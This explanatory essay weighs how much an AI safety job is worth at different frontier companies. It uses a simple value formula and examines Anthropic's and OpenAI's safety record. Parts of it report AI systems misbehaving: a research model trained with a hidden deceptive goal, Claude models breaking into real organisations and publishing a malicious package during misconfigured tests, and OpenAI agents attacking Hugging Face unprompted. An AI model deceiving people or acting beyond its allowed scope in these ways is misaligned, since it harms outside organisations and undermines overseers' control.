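# How the value of an AI safety job depends on which company one joins

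## What makes the same safety job worth more at one company than at another

A frontier AI company trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. These companies also hire people into safety roles, jobs whose main task is to reduce harm from AI. Much of this work aims to reduce catastrophic risk, the risk of very large and possibly irreversible harm from people misusing a model or losing control of one. For someone who has decided to do safety work at a frontier company, the choice of company matters because the same job can do much more for safety at one than at another, and at some it may even do net harm.

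Suppose an engineer with a few years' experience testing models has offers from two companies. Company A has some of the strongest models in the world and a large safety team, while company B has weaker models and a very small safety team. If she turns down A, someone nearly as good will take the job and do most of the same work, whereas the work at B may not get done without her. But B may never build a system that much depends on, in which case making its systems safe matters less.

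### The five companies in December 2026

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit) whose shares began trading on 19 November. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but then paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

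A restructuring in October 2025 put OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, under the control of a non-profit foundation, with Microsoft as a large shareholder. OpenAI's latest models, released on 17 November, are GPT-6.2 Astra, for difficult professional and research work, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyday use (Realitatea, *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol*, 2026).

Google owns Google DeepMind, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, took charge of it in its present form in 2023. Google released three models in November. According to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, Gemini 4 Carbon is for the hardest long projects, Hydrogen is for quick everyday tasks, and Neon is between them.

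Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and controls most of its shareholder votes, and Alexandr Wang leads its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta says in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that its most capable models are the Muse Wonder series of 12 October. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) reported that a small, cheap model called Muse Ember followed on 9 November.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Musk said on 10 November that xAI's unreleased Grok 4.8 would not be as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and would be released first to a limited group of users, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

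Customers can use the November models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI only through online services, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Other developers release open weights, which means anyone can download, run and modify a model's trained parameters. This difference changes what a safety team can do after release.

### What safety staff do, and what they need from the employer

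*Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours (2023), lists technical safety research, governance work, company policy on safe release, and information security as the main kinds of safety role. These kinds of work have stayed the same since the guide's last substantial revision in August 2024, even though the companies have changed a great deal. Evaluations and safeguards have grown large enough to treat separately.

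Alignment researchers try to make models do what their developers intend, and to find out when they do not. Some study the computations inside a model, a field called interpretability. Alignment researchers need computing power and access to strong models. 80,000 Hours lists both among the advantages of working inside an AI company, along with better infrastructure and stronger collaborators. But a company can give its safety researchers little of any of these. Once a researcher publishes a method, however, any developer can use it, whatever her own managers think of it.

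Evaluators measure what a model can do and how it behaves. Before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, it ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour across thousands of simulated scenarios. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), outside evaluators also tested the model, including METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Evaluators can therefore do some of this work without joining a company, if the company gives them access. They depend more heavily on the company after testing, because a worrying result doesn't reduce risk until someone with authority delays the release, adds a protection or stops a training run.

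Safeguards staff build the filters, monitors and access rules around a model. For example, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*, Anthropic's two November models share an underlying architecture, but Fable has protections against cyber and biological misuse and is open to the public, while only approved organisations may use Mythos. How strict to make the filters is partly a commercial decision, because every filter also blocks some harmless requests from paying customers.

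Security staff protect the model's weights from theft. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring and can try to train away its protections. Security staff need their employer's consent for nearly everything they do, including spending money, setting up new computer systems and limiting what colleagues may access. Scripps News reported that Anthropic is using part of its six-week training delay to set up computing systems that protect weights better. No security engineer could have ordered that alone. At a developer that publishes its weights, this job largely ends when the model is released.

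Policy staff write and apply the company's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Some also deal with governments. A framework restrains a company only as far as its leaders follow it, so policy staff depend on those leaders about as much as security engineers do. But one company's framework can also lead others to adopt their own. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar frameworks within a year. This is its impression from the sequence of events, and nobody knows how soon the other two would have acted anyway.

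An alignment researcher who is free to publish can do useful work even if the company's leaders are indifferent to safety, but a security engineer or a policy writer usually cannot.

### A formula for comparing offers

Four quantities cover most of what people argue about when they compare companies:

*V* = *p* × *r* + *e* − *a*

*V* is the marginal value of taking the job, which is the difference between what happens if the person takes it and what happens if they don't. The terms *r*, *e* and *a* must all be in the same unit. One point could stand for a one-in-a-million change in the probability of catastrophe, but the choice of unit doesn't affect which offer has the higher value.

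The first term, *p*, is the probability that the outcome depends on this company's systems. A candidate has to guess it from the company's computing power and talent, and from whether they think the most important factor is who reaches very powerful AI first. A 2024 discussion thread, *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, opens with the argument that Google DeepMind may well build the smartest models because it has many talented people and a great deal of computing power, so safety researchers should want it to have a flourishing safety department.

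The next quantity, *r*, is the fall in catastrophic risk that the hire brings if the outcome does depend on this company. The right comparison is with the person the company would otherwise have hired. 80,000 Hours points out that an offer is some reason to think the candidate would do the work better than the next in line, and that many safety posts are hard to fill. Both points raise *r*. A large team will often lower it, since colleagues would cover part of the work anyway.

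The formula multiplies *r* by *p* because safety work that stays inside a company helps only if that company's systems turn out to matter. It does not multiply *e*, the safety gained when others adopt the work, by *p*. Exportable research, which other developers can adopt because it has been published or otherwise shared, can be used in the decisive system no matter who builds it. One reply in the 2024 thread makes this case for Google DeepMind, arguing that if alignment research is published, readers should not hold its origin too much against it. The reply is right about *e*, but it does not settle whether the same researcher would publish more or better work somewhere else.

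Last, *a* is the risk added by helping the company or its rivals go faster, which safety work can also do. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This method made models easier to control and also more useful, and it arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much alignment research lowers risk on balance, but notes sharp disagreement about which research does.

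When one company speeds up, it can also set off racing, in which other companies go faster or cut safety work because they fear a rival will get ahead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Release dates fit that description. By TecAdmin's count, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November. Such close releases suggest that a modest speed-up at one company could put pressure on the others, though they don't prove that anyone cut safety work.

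Rivals also supply one another directly. OpenAI has agreed to keep its GPT-6 models on Grok Build, a SpaceX coding tool, according to Business Today's *OpenAI reverses course, keeps GPT 6 models on SpaceX owned Grok Build*. Programmers at a competing lab might in principle work faster with a model that OpenAI's staff improved, although the agreement limits how customers may use the models and their outputs.

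Some people would give *a* the opposite sign at certain companies. If an unusually responsible developer moves faster, it may keep less careful projects from taking the lead, in which case speeding it up lowers risk. 80,000 Hours accepts that this is possible if such a company exists. A candidate who relies on this argument needs evidence about the specific employer, and its mission statement is weak evidence.

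### The two offers worked through

All the numbers below are invented. They serve only to show how the terms interact, and they describe no real company.

| | Offer A: large team, strong company | Offer B: very small team, weaker company |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| *r* | 10 | 40 |
| *p* × *r* | 3 | 2 |
| *e* | 2 | 0.5 |
| *a* | 3 | 0.5 |
| *V* | 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 |

The engineer would achieve four times as much at company B as at company A if B's systems turned out to matter, but they are only a sixth as likely to matter as A's. Her work would reach a wider audience at company A, but it would also speed up AI development more there, so overall the two offers are equally valuable.

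A small change is enough to break the tie. If she raises *p* for company B from 0.05 to 0.06, the value of offer B rises to 2.4. The same increase in *p* at company A raises offer A only to 2.1, because adding 0.01 to *p* adds 0.01 times *r* to the offer's value, and *r* is four times larger at B. If instead one more developer adopts the work she does at company A, and *e* there rises from 2 to 2.5, offer A is worth half a point more than offer B.

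Offer A's total is also more sensitive to errors in her estimates. Its 2 points are 5 of benefit minus 3 of harm, while offer B's are 2.5 of benefit minus 0.5 of harm. If she has been too hopeful about both jobs, so that every benefit should be a fifth smaller and every harm a fifth larger, A falls to 0.4 and B to 1.4. If she has been too gloomy by the same proportion, A rises to 3.6 and B to 2.6. A candidate who suspects herself of wishful thinking therefore has some reason to prefer B.

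But an estimate of a probability as low as 0.05 can easily be off by more than a fifth. One sensible person might put company B's chance at 0.02 and another at 0.10, and neither could show that the other was wrong. Offer B is worth 0.8 at the lower estimate and 4 at the higher.

The choice of company also matters more in some roles than in others, and it matters most for people whose work is used only by their employer. For a security engineer whose work is all internal, *e* is zero at both companies. With everything else unchanged, A is worth nothing and B is worth 1.5. (Guarding weights probably speeds a company up less than alignment research does, so *a* should be lower too, which would help A more.) For a researcher who publishes nearly everything and whose methods other developers adopt, *e* might be 10 at both companies, which makes the offers worth 10 and 11.5. The gap is still 1.5,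 but either job is now well worth taking, so the researcher can give more weight to where she will do her best work.

Nobody has measured *p*, *r*, *e* or *a* for any of these companies. The review by 80,000 Hours draws on three surveys of people it regards as experts, which are evidence of informed opinion, not of results. 80,000 Hours considers the impact of these jobs hard to assess, and the question of who would otherwise do the work usually too hard to model. A candidate who writes down a value such as 0.05 is recording a hunch. People can still use the formula to locate a disagreement. In the 2024 thread, one participant who prefers Anthropic argues that outsiders and staff could still change its culture, while Google DeepMind is too large and complex for its culture to be fixed. This is a claim about *r*, so better figures on Google's computing power would not show whether it is right.

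The formula also leaves out how the job changes the person who takes it. 80,000 Hours thinks that skills and connections can outweigh direct impact for someone early in a career, and it warns that colleagues may gradually talk a newcomer out of well-founded worries. A junior candidate could reasonably take the offer with the lower *V* if she would learn more there.

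## Anthropic: a company founded on safety that also pushes the frontier

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They wanted a company that put safety first, and they believed it would have to build its own advanced models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023) gives a firsthand account of an early experiment that shows why. Researcher Evan Hubinger was working on a version of Claude that would deliberately deceive people. It would have an open goal, such as answering helpfully, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team wanted to find out whether reinforcement learning from human feedback would remove the deception, a test that requires a capable model and permission to retrain it.

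In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that a leading company can pull its rivals more strongly towards better practice, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In the formula, *e* and *a* may both be high for a safety hire at Anthropic, and people who accept this still disagree about which is larger.

### The case for joining

Anthropic's leaders seem to mean what they say about catastrophe. In October 2025 David Sacks, who ran AI policy at the White House, accused the co-founder Jack Clark of spreading fear to bend regulation in the company's favour. Albergotti (2025), a reporter with years of experience weighing corporate claims, disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern. Shaya Zarkesh is a more useful witness, because he left Anthropic partly out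 of doubt that its existence made the world better. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he is still confident that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But sincere people can still do harm, and how leaders act when safety requires a sacrifice is better evidence than their sincerity.

The safety teams are also large. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, about 60 research teams at Anthropic were working in late 2025 on threats, safeguards and the economic effects of AI, so not all of them did safety work in the narrow sense. The Frontier Red Team tests each new version of Claude for the damage it could do, with special attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to how much the model can do on its own. Another group studies how Claude makes decisions internally. Most major AI companies have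 a red team, but the number of people on Anthropic's teams might set it apart. One more hire may add less to a large team, though.

The most distinctive part of the case is that Anthropic can influence rivals by example, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". He writes that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some candidates join partly because of it, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and that rivals can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

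Amodei has a stake in his account, and he calls the practice only "X". At least two publicly known practices could fit. One is publishing a safety framework, since 80,000 Hours has the impression that Anthropic's helped to prompt those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other is letting outside evaluators work inside the company. When Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman also said that slowing the frontier had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, so OpenAI might have done something similar anyway. But its pledge was so specific, and came so soon after Anthropic's, that OpenAI was most likely copying Anthropic.

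The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but doubts some of the testimony behind it. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to name X as a reason for joining, whether or not it affected the decision, and this could mislead rivals about what recruits want. His larger objection is that Anthropic's example leads other companies to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as well as to adopt better practices, and that even the best current practices are woefully inadequate.

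If the argument from example is right, most of the credit belongs to the company and very little to its next employee. An evaluator whose test other developers copy adds to *e*, but a new employee doesn't if her team would have set the same example without her. People can also use the recruiting channel without joining, since a candidate who rejects Anthropic over some practice can tell its managers why.

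### Carlsmith's reasons and the objections he raised himself

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* gives an unusually full account of his decision to join the company. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he came to lead a team that examined arguments about AI risk. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave.

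He concedes that the job may not address the main danger, because most of the risk of losing control may come from models that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would not help with those. He gives this argument some weight, but he also thinks that a model could cause a catastrophe while following badly written instructions. He adds that what the instructions say will affect how hard it is to make a model obey them, and is relevant to misuse by people seeking power. He expected to learn a great deal in any case, because he had written about frontier companies for years from a distance.

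Carlsmith argues more broadly that frontier companies are unusually well placed to do alignment research on the strongest models and share it, demonstrate frightening model behaviour to the public, and support regulation or pauses with some credibility. He thinks Anthropic is more likely than most to do these things, and that their value outweighs the harm of adding to the race. He is less sure of this than he would like to be, and he is wary of any hope that depends on Anthropic doing them at a heavy commercial cost.

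Even if Anthropic did more harm than good, Carlsmith would not treat that as decisive against working there. He accepts that an employee should by default expect to strengthen whatever the employer is already doing, but a particular person's work can counteract it. He knows safety researchers at companies he thinks are worse than Anthropic, and he believes they are right to be there. The difference between a person's effect and the company's matters for every company in this comparison, because *V* measures the hire, not the employer.

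Carlsmith considers the complaint that Anthropic already absorbs too much of the field's talent. Concentration can produce groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company, and leave the whole field exposed if one organisation goes wrong. Some of those people would also do more good elsewhere. Carlsmith calls this a real concern and gives a mostly personal answer, that the work he wanted to do was notably better for him at Anthropic than anywhere else. That answer doesn't apply to an engineer who could build much the same safeguards at three companies. Beyond that, Carlsmith says he is "biting the bullet", accepting the downsides without trying to refute the objection.

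Another objection is that the priority should be enforceable limits on AI development, ideally worldwide. Companies have strong incentives to resist such limits, so people who want them should perhaps work elsewhere. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but argues that most kinds of restraint buy time for safety research, which somebody has to do. He adds that a company can itself promote restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger and backing suitable laws. One reader replied that Carlsmith could do more as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator working for an international treaty. Carlsmith had chosen not to explain his thinking about his other options, so outsiders can't judge that comparison.

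Later events partly support his second answer. Amodei has proposed legislation that would let regulators block the release, and even the training, of dangerous models. But he has also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while many advocates of restraint want a pause.

Carlsmith did not mean his move as an endorsement. He thinks there is a double-digit percent chance that this technology destroys humanity's future, and that no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He writes that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

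### Zarkesh's case against

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left in about August 2026. He first researched reinforcement learning for computer use, in which a model learns to operate a computer by trial and reward, and later led a team that ran internal research infrastructure. His letter is good evidence of how people who build the models think about staying ahead. He did not work on safety, so it is weak evidence of what safety teams can get done.

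The argument starts from a belief that drew Zarkesh to Anthropic, that the company is more likely than its rivals to do good. If that is true, keeping Anthropic ahead helps the world. Any safety measure that might let a rival overtake it then has a moral downside as well as a commercial one, and compromises become easier to excuse. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

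The same belief leads to distrust, because it depends on a low opinion of everyone else. The better OpenAI's intentions look, the harder it is for people at Anthropic to justify their own speed, which gives them a motive to keep thinking badly of Altman. People who build their identity around altruism find it very uncomfortable to suspect that their work does harm, and Zarkesh did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

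He finds the pattern in the company's history. Anthropic's leaders were at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. They then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He also gives two examples of safety policies that Anthropic abandoned because of competition. It reversed a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it keeps no record of a customer's exchanges with the model. It also removed its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions.

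Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's openness and safety practices gave other companies a standard to follow, and that its alignment research has been useful. He also credits it with helping politicians draft regulation and making many more people aware of the risks. He regards its recent decisions to admit outside evaluators, delay a training run and move researchers to safety work as meaningful sacrifices.

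His argument explains how a mistaken belief could survive inside Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the belief is mistaken. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, some compromises to keep it near the front may be worth making. Staff at any company who think their employer is the safest are tempted to reason this way. The letter does justify giving less weight to the confidence of current employees. Carlsmith foresaw this problem and planned to stay in touch with people who held different views. Zarkesh's experience suggests that this is hard to do from inside, since his own views changed most after he left, over three months and hundreds of conversations.

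Much of what Zarkesh fears has not happened yet. Any agreement to slow down will suit some companies better than others, and it will leave some decisions to the companies' judgement, so rivals will have to trust one another to be fair. Zarkesh doubts that Anthropic's people will find it easy to support a scheme that makes them lose their position, even after OpenAI published its training losses, which he considers a gesture of good faith.

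### Whether Anthropic has sped up the race

Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by pushing the frontier forward itself and by helping Chinese developers through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). He also believes its progress pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He offers no measurements of these effects.

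The claim about Anthropic's own speed has the best evidence. METR reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that its models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that METR's researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI. This shows that Anthropic has become faster, but not that it has made anyone else faster, and AI may be speeding up research at its rivals in much the same way.

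Evidence that Anthropic puts pressure on rivals is weaker. Amodei concedes that it could happen, but the closely spaced releases of November don't show who was pushing whom. In Albergotti's article, the commentator Liron Shapira describes a different route: if people so worried about AI build it anyway, everybody else feels entitled to build it too. That is plausible but very hard to test. OpenAI and Google were building large models before Anthropic existed, so they didn't need its example to start.

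There is also some evidence of restraint. Anthropic at first limited Claude to users it had approved, and Carlsmith believes the company took costly steps in its early years to avoid pushing the frontier. He says some early investors seem to have understood this as a commitment. If it was one, he thinks breaking it was bad and a reason to trust the company's other commitments less. If Anthropic was sincerely reluctant to push the frontier but never committed not to, he judges its later change of course less harshly.

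The hardest question is what would have happened without Anthropic. Carlsmith feels worse about an AI industry without it, but he warns that the comparison has to include what its staff would be doing instead. If they had stayed at OpenAI or gone to Google, those companies might have moved faster, perhaps with more safety-minded employees, whereas the frontier might have advanced more slowly if they had gone to universities and non-profits.

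Anthropic has probably made the race somewhat faster, since its own chief executive accepts that a leader has this effect. None of these writers estimates by how much. Carlsmith and Zarkesh both know the subject well but lean in opposite directions on whether the company does more good than harm. Either way, a safety hire should count only her own share in *a*, which will usually be larger if she works in alignment research than in security.

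### The dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally required a set of protections for each level of capability. Staff would test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the results would determine which AI Safety Level (ASL) applied. If the protections for that level weren't ready, the company would not release the model.

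Anthropic had loosened parts of its safety policy before 2026. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the warning signs its evaluators would test for. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without publishing those detailed tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. This was true, but the company had first promised more than thresholds.

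Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, made a much bigger change. Until then, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If it has such a lead, it must still delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. The new version also relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which are plans for future safeguards, and on Risk Reports. Thezvi thinks well of the risk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have published because they often contain facts that embarrass the company.

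Anthropic made the change because of competition. The argument is that if it stopped while close rivals carried on, less careful developers would set the pace and the world might be no safer. That could well be right, but Zarkesh warns about this reasoning because it treats staying in the race as a safety measure.

The leading American companies are so closely matched that the condition for a compulsory delay may often go unmet, and when Anthropic does have a lead, the delay could last only a few months. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But he named no test result that would change his mind, and thezvi points out that he did not explain why he expects to notice in time.

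This matters most to the people who write and apply the policy. Under the old pledge, a policy writer who believed that safeguards were inadequate could point to a rule that required a pause. Now she may first have to show that the company has enough of a lead over its competitors to pause. If it doesn't, she must persuade its leaders to pause even though the policy doesn't require it. Three months before version 3.0, Carlsmith already took the earlier revisions as a sign of how little voluntary policies can be relied on when competition intensifies.

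### Tests that broke into real organisations

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Its staff found the breaches by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and the company declined to name the victims, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The tests were misconfigured, so models meant to attack practice targets reached real ones. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and reported that the tests went back to April. A malicious package that Mythos 5 made for PyPI, a public library of Python software, ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

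OpenAI, Google and Meta all reported that their own models had broken into outside organisations this year, so Anthropic's breaches don't show that it was more careless than its rivals. But its safety reputation and large staff did not prevent a basic containment failure or ensure that it was found quickly. Anthropic announced its findings nine days after OpenAI disclosed a breach, which suggests that OpenAI's accident prompted the search, although Anthropic may have begun looking earlier.

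In a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By the end of November it had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei considers typical of what AI tools are now finding across the industry. This is a reason for an evaluator or security engineer to join, because the work plainly needs doing. It also suggests that candidates shouldn't assume a company with so many safety researchers has basic safeguards in place.

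### The two essays on slowing down

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

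Dario Amodei saw little sense in earlier calls to pause, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees about how much time is needed. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think making the risk very small would take many years, and therefore probably an agreement with China. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate from there. If they are right, the steps Anthropic has taken so far give alignment researchers very little of the time they need.

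The September essay committed Anthropic to one immediate step, giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access to the company much like an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether staff follow the company's stated safety practices, and help assess models during and after training. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Thezvi reports that evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies also want to protect their trade secrets. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its speed is some evidence that the arrangement works anyway, since the company can't have wanted that published just before it asked everyone to slow down.

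In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced further steps, including postponing pretraining (the long first stage of training) of Anthropic's next model until January. The company will extend the delay if its safety work isn't satisfactory by then. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the fullest account of the staffing changes. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

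Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, nobody may use the model for research that makes future models more capable. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. That exemption could be broad, because alignment methods often make models more useful too. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's own.

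It's not clear how much any of this costs. Scripps News reported that Amodei describes the delays in launching models as costly, but Anthropic's newly listed shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the training delay. One day's share price proves little, though investors evidently weren't alarmed. Carlsmith had doubted that Anthropic would do the right thing at a heavy commercial cost, and a six-week delay is too mild a test to show whether he was right.

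Who brought these steps about also matters to someone considering a safety role. The September essay shows signs of staff pressure. By the start of that month, more than 1,100 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei used the letter's title for his proposal and linked to a website of the same name. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had also resigned with a public warning shortly before the essay came out. But Amodei and two of his co-founders signed the letter themselves, so staff may have been pressing for something the company's leaders already supported. Signing the letter also doesn't show that someone works on safety, and the letter's request, as Fortune describes it, doesn't concern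 embedded evaluators.

The November steps are harder to trace. Six days before the second essay, the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Most of the preparation must have begun before the Axios article appeared, because a company doesn't fix 18,000 security issues or set up restricted computing clusters in six days. Worried employees could have argued for the delay in private long before the article. Amodei said only that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

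There is even less evidence about the transfers and the 14-day wait, since neither Amodei nor the press has said who proposed them. Some of the researchers wanted much more. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* reports, citing Axios, that some had called for a pause in training increasingly powerful models, and that several employees doubted how seriously management took safety. In his second essay, Amodei gave them a delay of at least six weeks but rejected a general pause.

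## OpenAI: safety teams that gained and lost influence

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a large amount of computing power for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to lead the work, under its co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team lasted ten months, which makes it a useful case for judging how far someone can rely on a company's promise when taking a safety job because of it.

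### The promise of 20%

OpenAI worded its promise of compute (computing power) in two ways in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In the opening paragraph, it announced a new team and promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to "this effort". Further down, it promised the same 20% to the problem of aligning superintelligence over the next four years, and said it expected "many teams to contribute". Most people who read only the opening would have thought the new team was getting the compute, but the later wording lets OpenAI give some of it to other teams.

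The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the company owed 20 units in total by July 2027, however much it bought in the meantime. OpenAI gave no timetable either. According to one source in Kahn's (2024) *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it at the end.

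Six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter. Researchers could ask for more chips between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

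Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, but two people gave similar accounts under their own names. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. William Saunders, who spent three years at OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed (Saunders (2024), *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). According to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, the team's share of compute was about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

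OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. In the summer of 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told American lawmakers that the company would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman then posted that the compute was for safety efforts "across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024). The 2023 announcement partly supports him, since OpenAI said there that it expected several teams to contribute. But the announcement was about aligning superintelligence, and it described the safety of current products as separate, existing work. The promise is much easier to keep if OpenAI counts product safety towards the 20%.

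Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back. Sutskever had voted to fire him and never returned to work. The team had no one else with enough standing to win arguments about compute. Another source said the shortage went back to the team's first days. If so, having a co-founder in charge had not been enough to get the team the compute it needed.

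Leike announced his resignation on 15 May 2024 and explained it two days later. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reports that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research, but had long disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and moving them to other work. Leike did not urge them to leave. Goldman (2024) quotes him telling OpenAI's staff that he believed they could change its culture and was counting on them.

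Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and described a different approach, which put much more weight on testing the models then in development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. A candidate can take this as a fair guide to the work OpenAI's leaders were willing to fund, which gave an evaluator better prospects there after May 2024 than a researcher working on a problem that would take ten years.

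### Who left, and why

OpenAI closed more teams after Superalignment. In October 2024 it broke up AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the work people do. In February 2026 it broke up Mission Alignment, a small group that promoted the company's stated mission. By April, Tech Brew had reported that OpenAI had closed most of its safety teams. A company representative replied "That's not, like, a thing" when the New Yorker asked to interview researchers working on existential safety.

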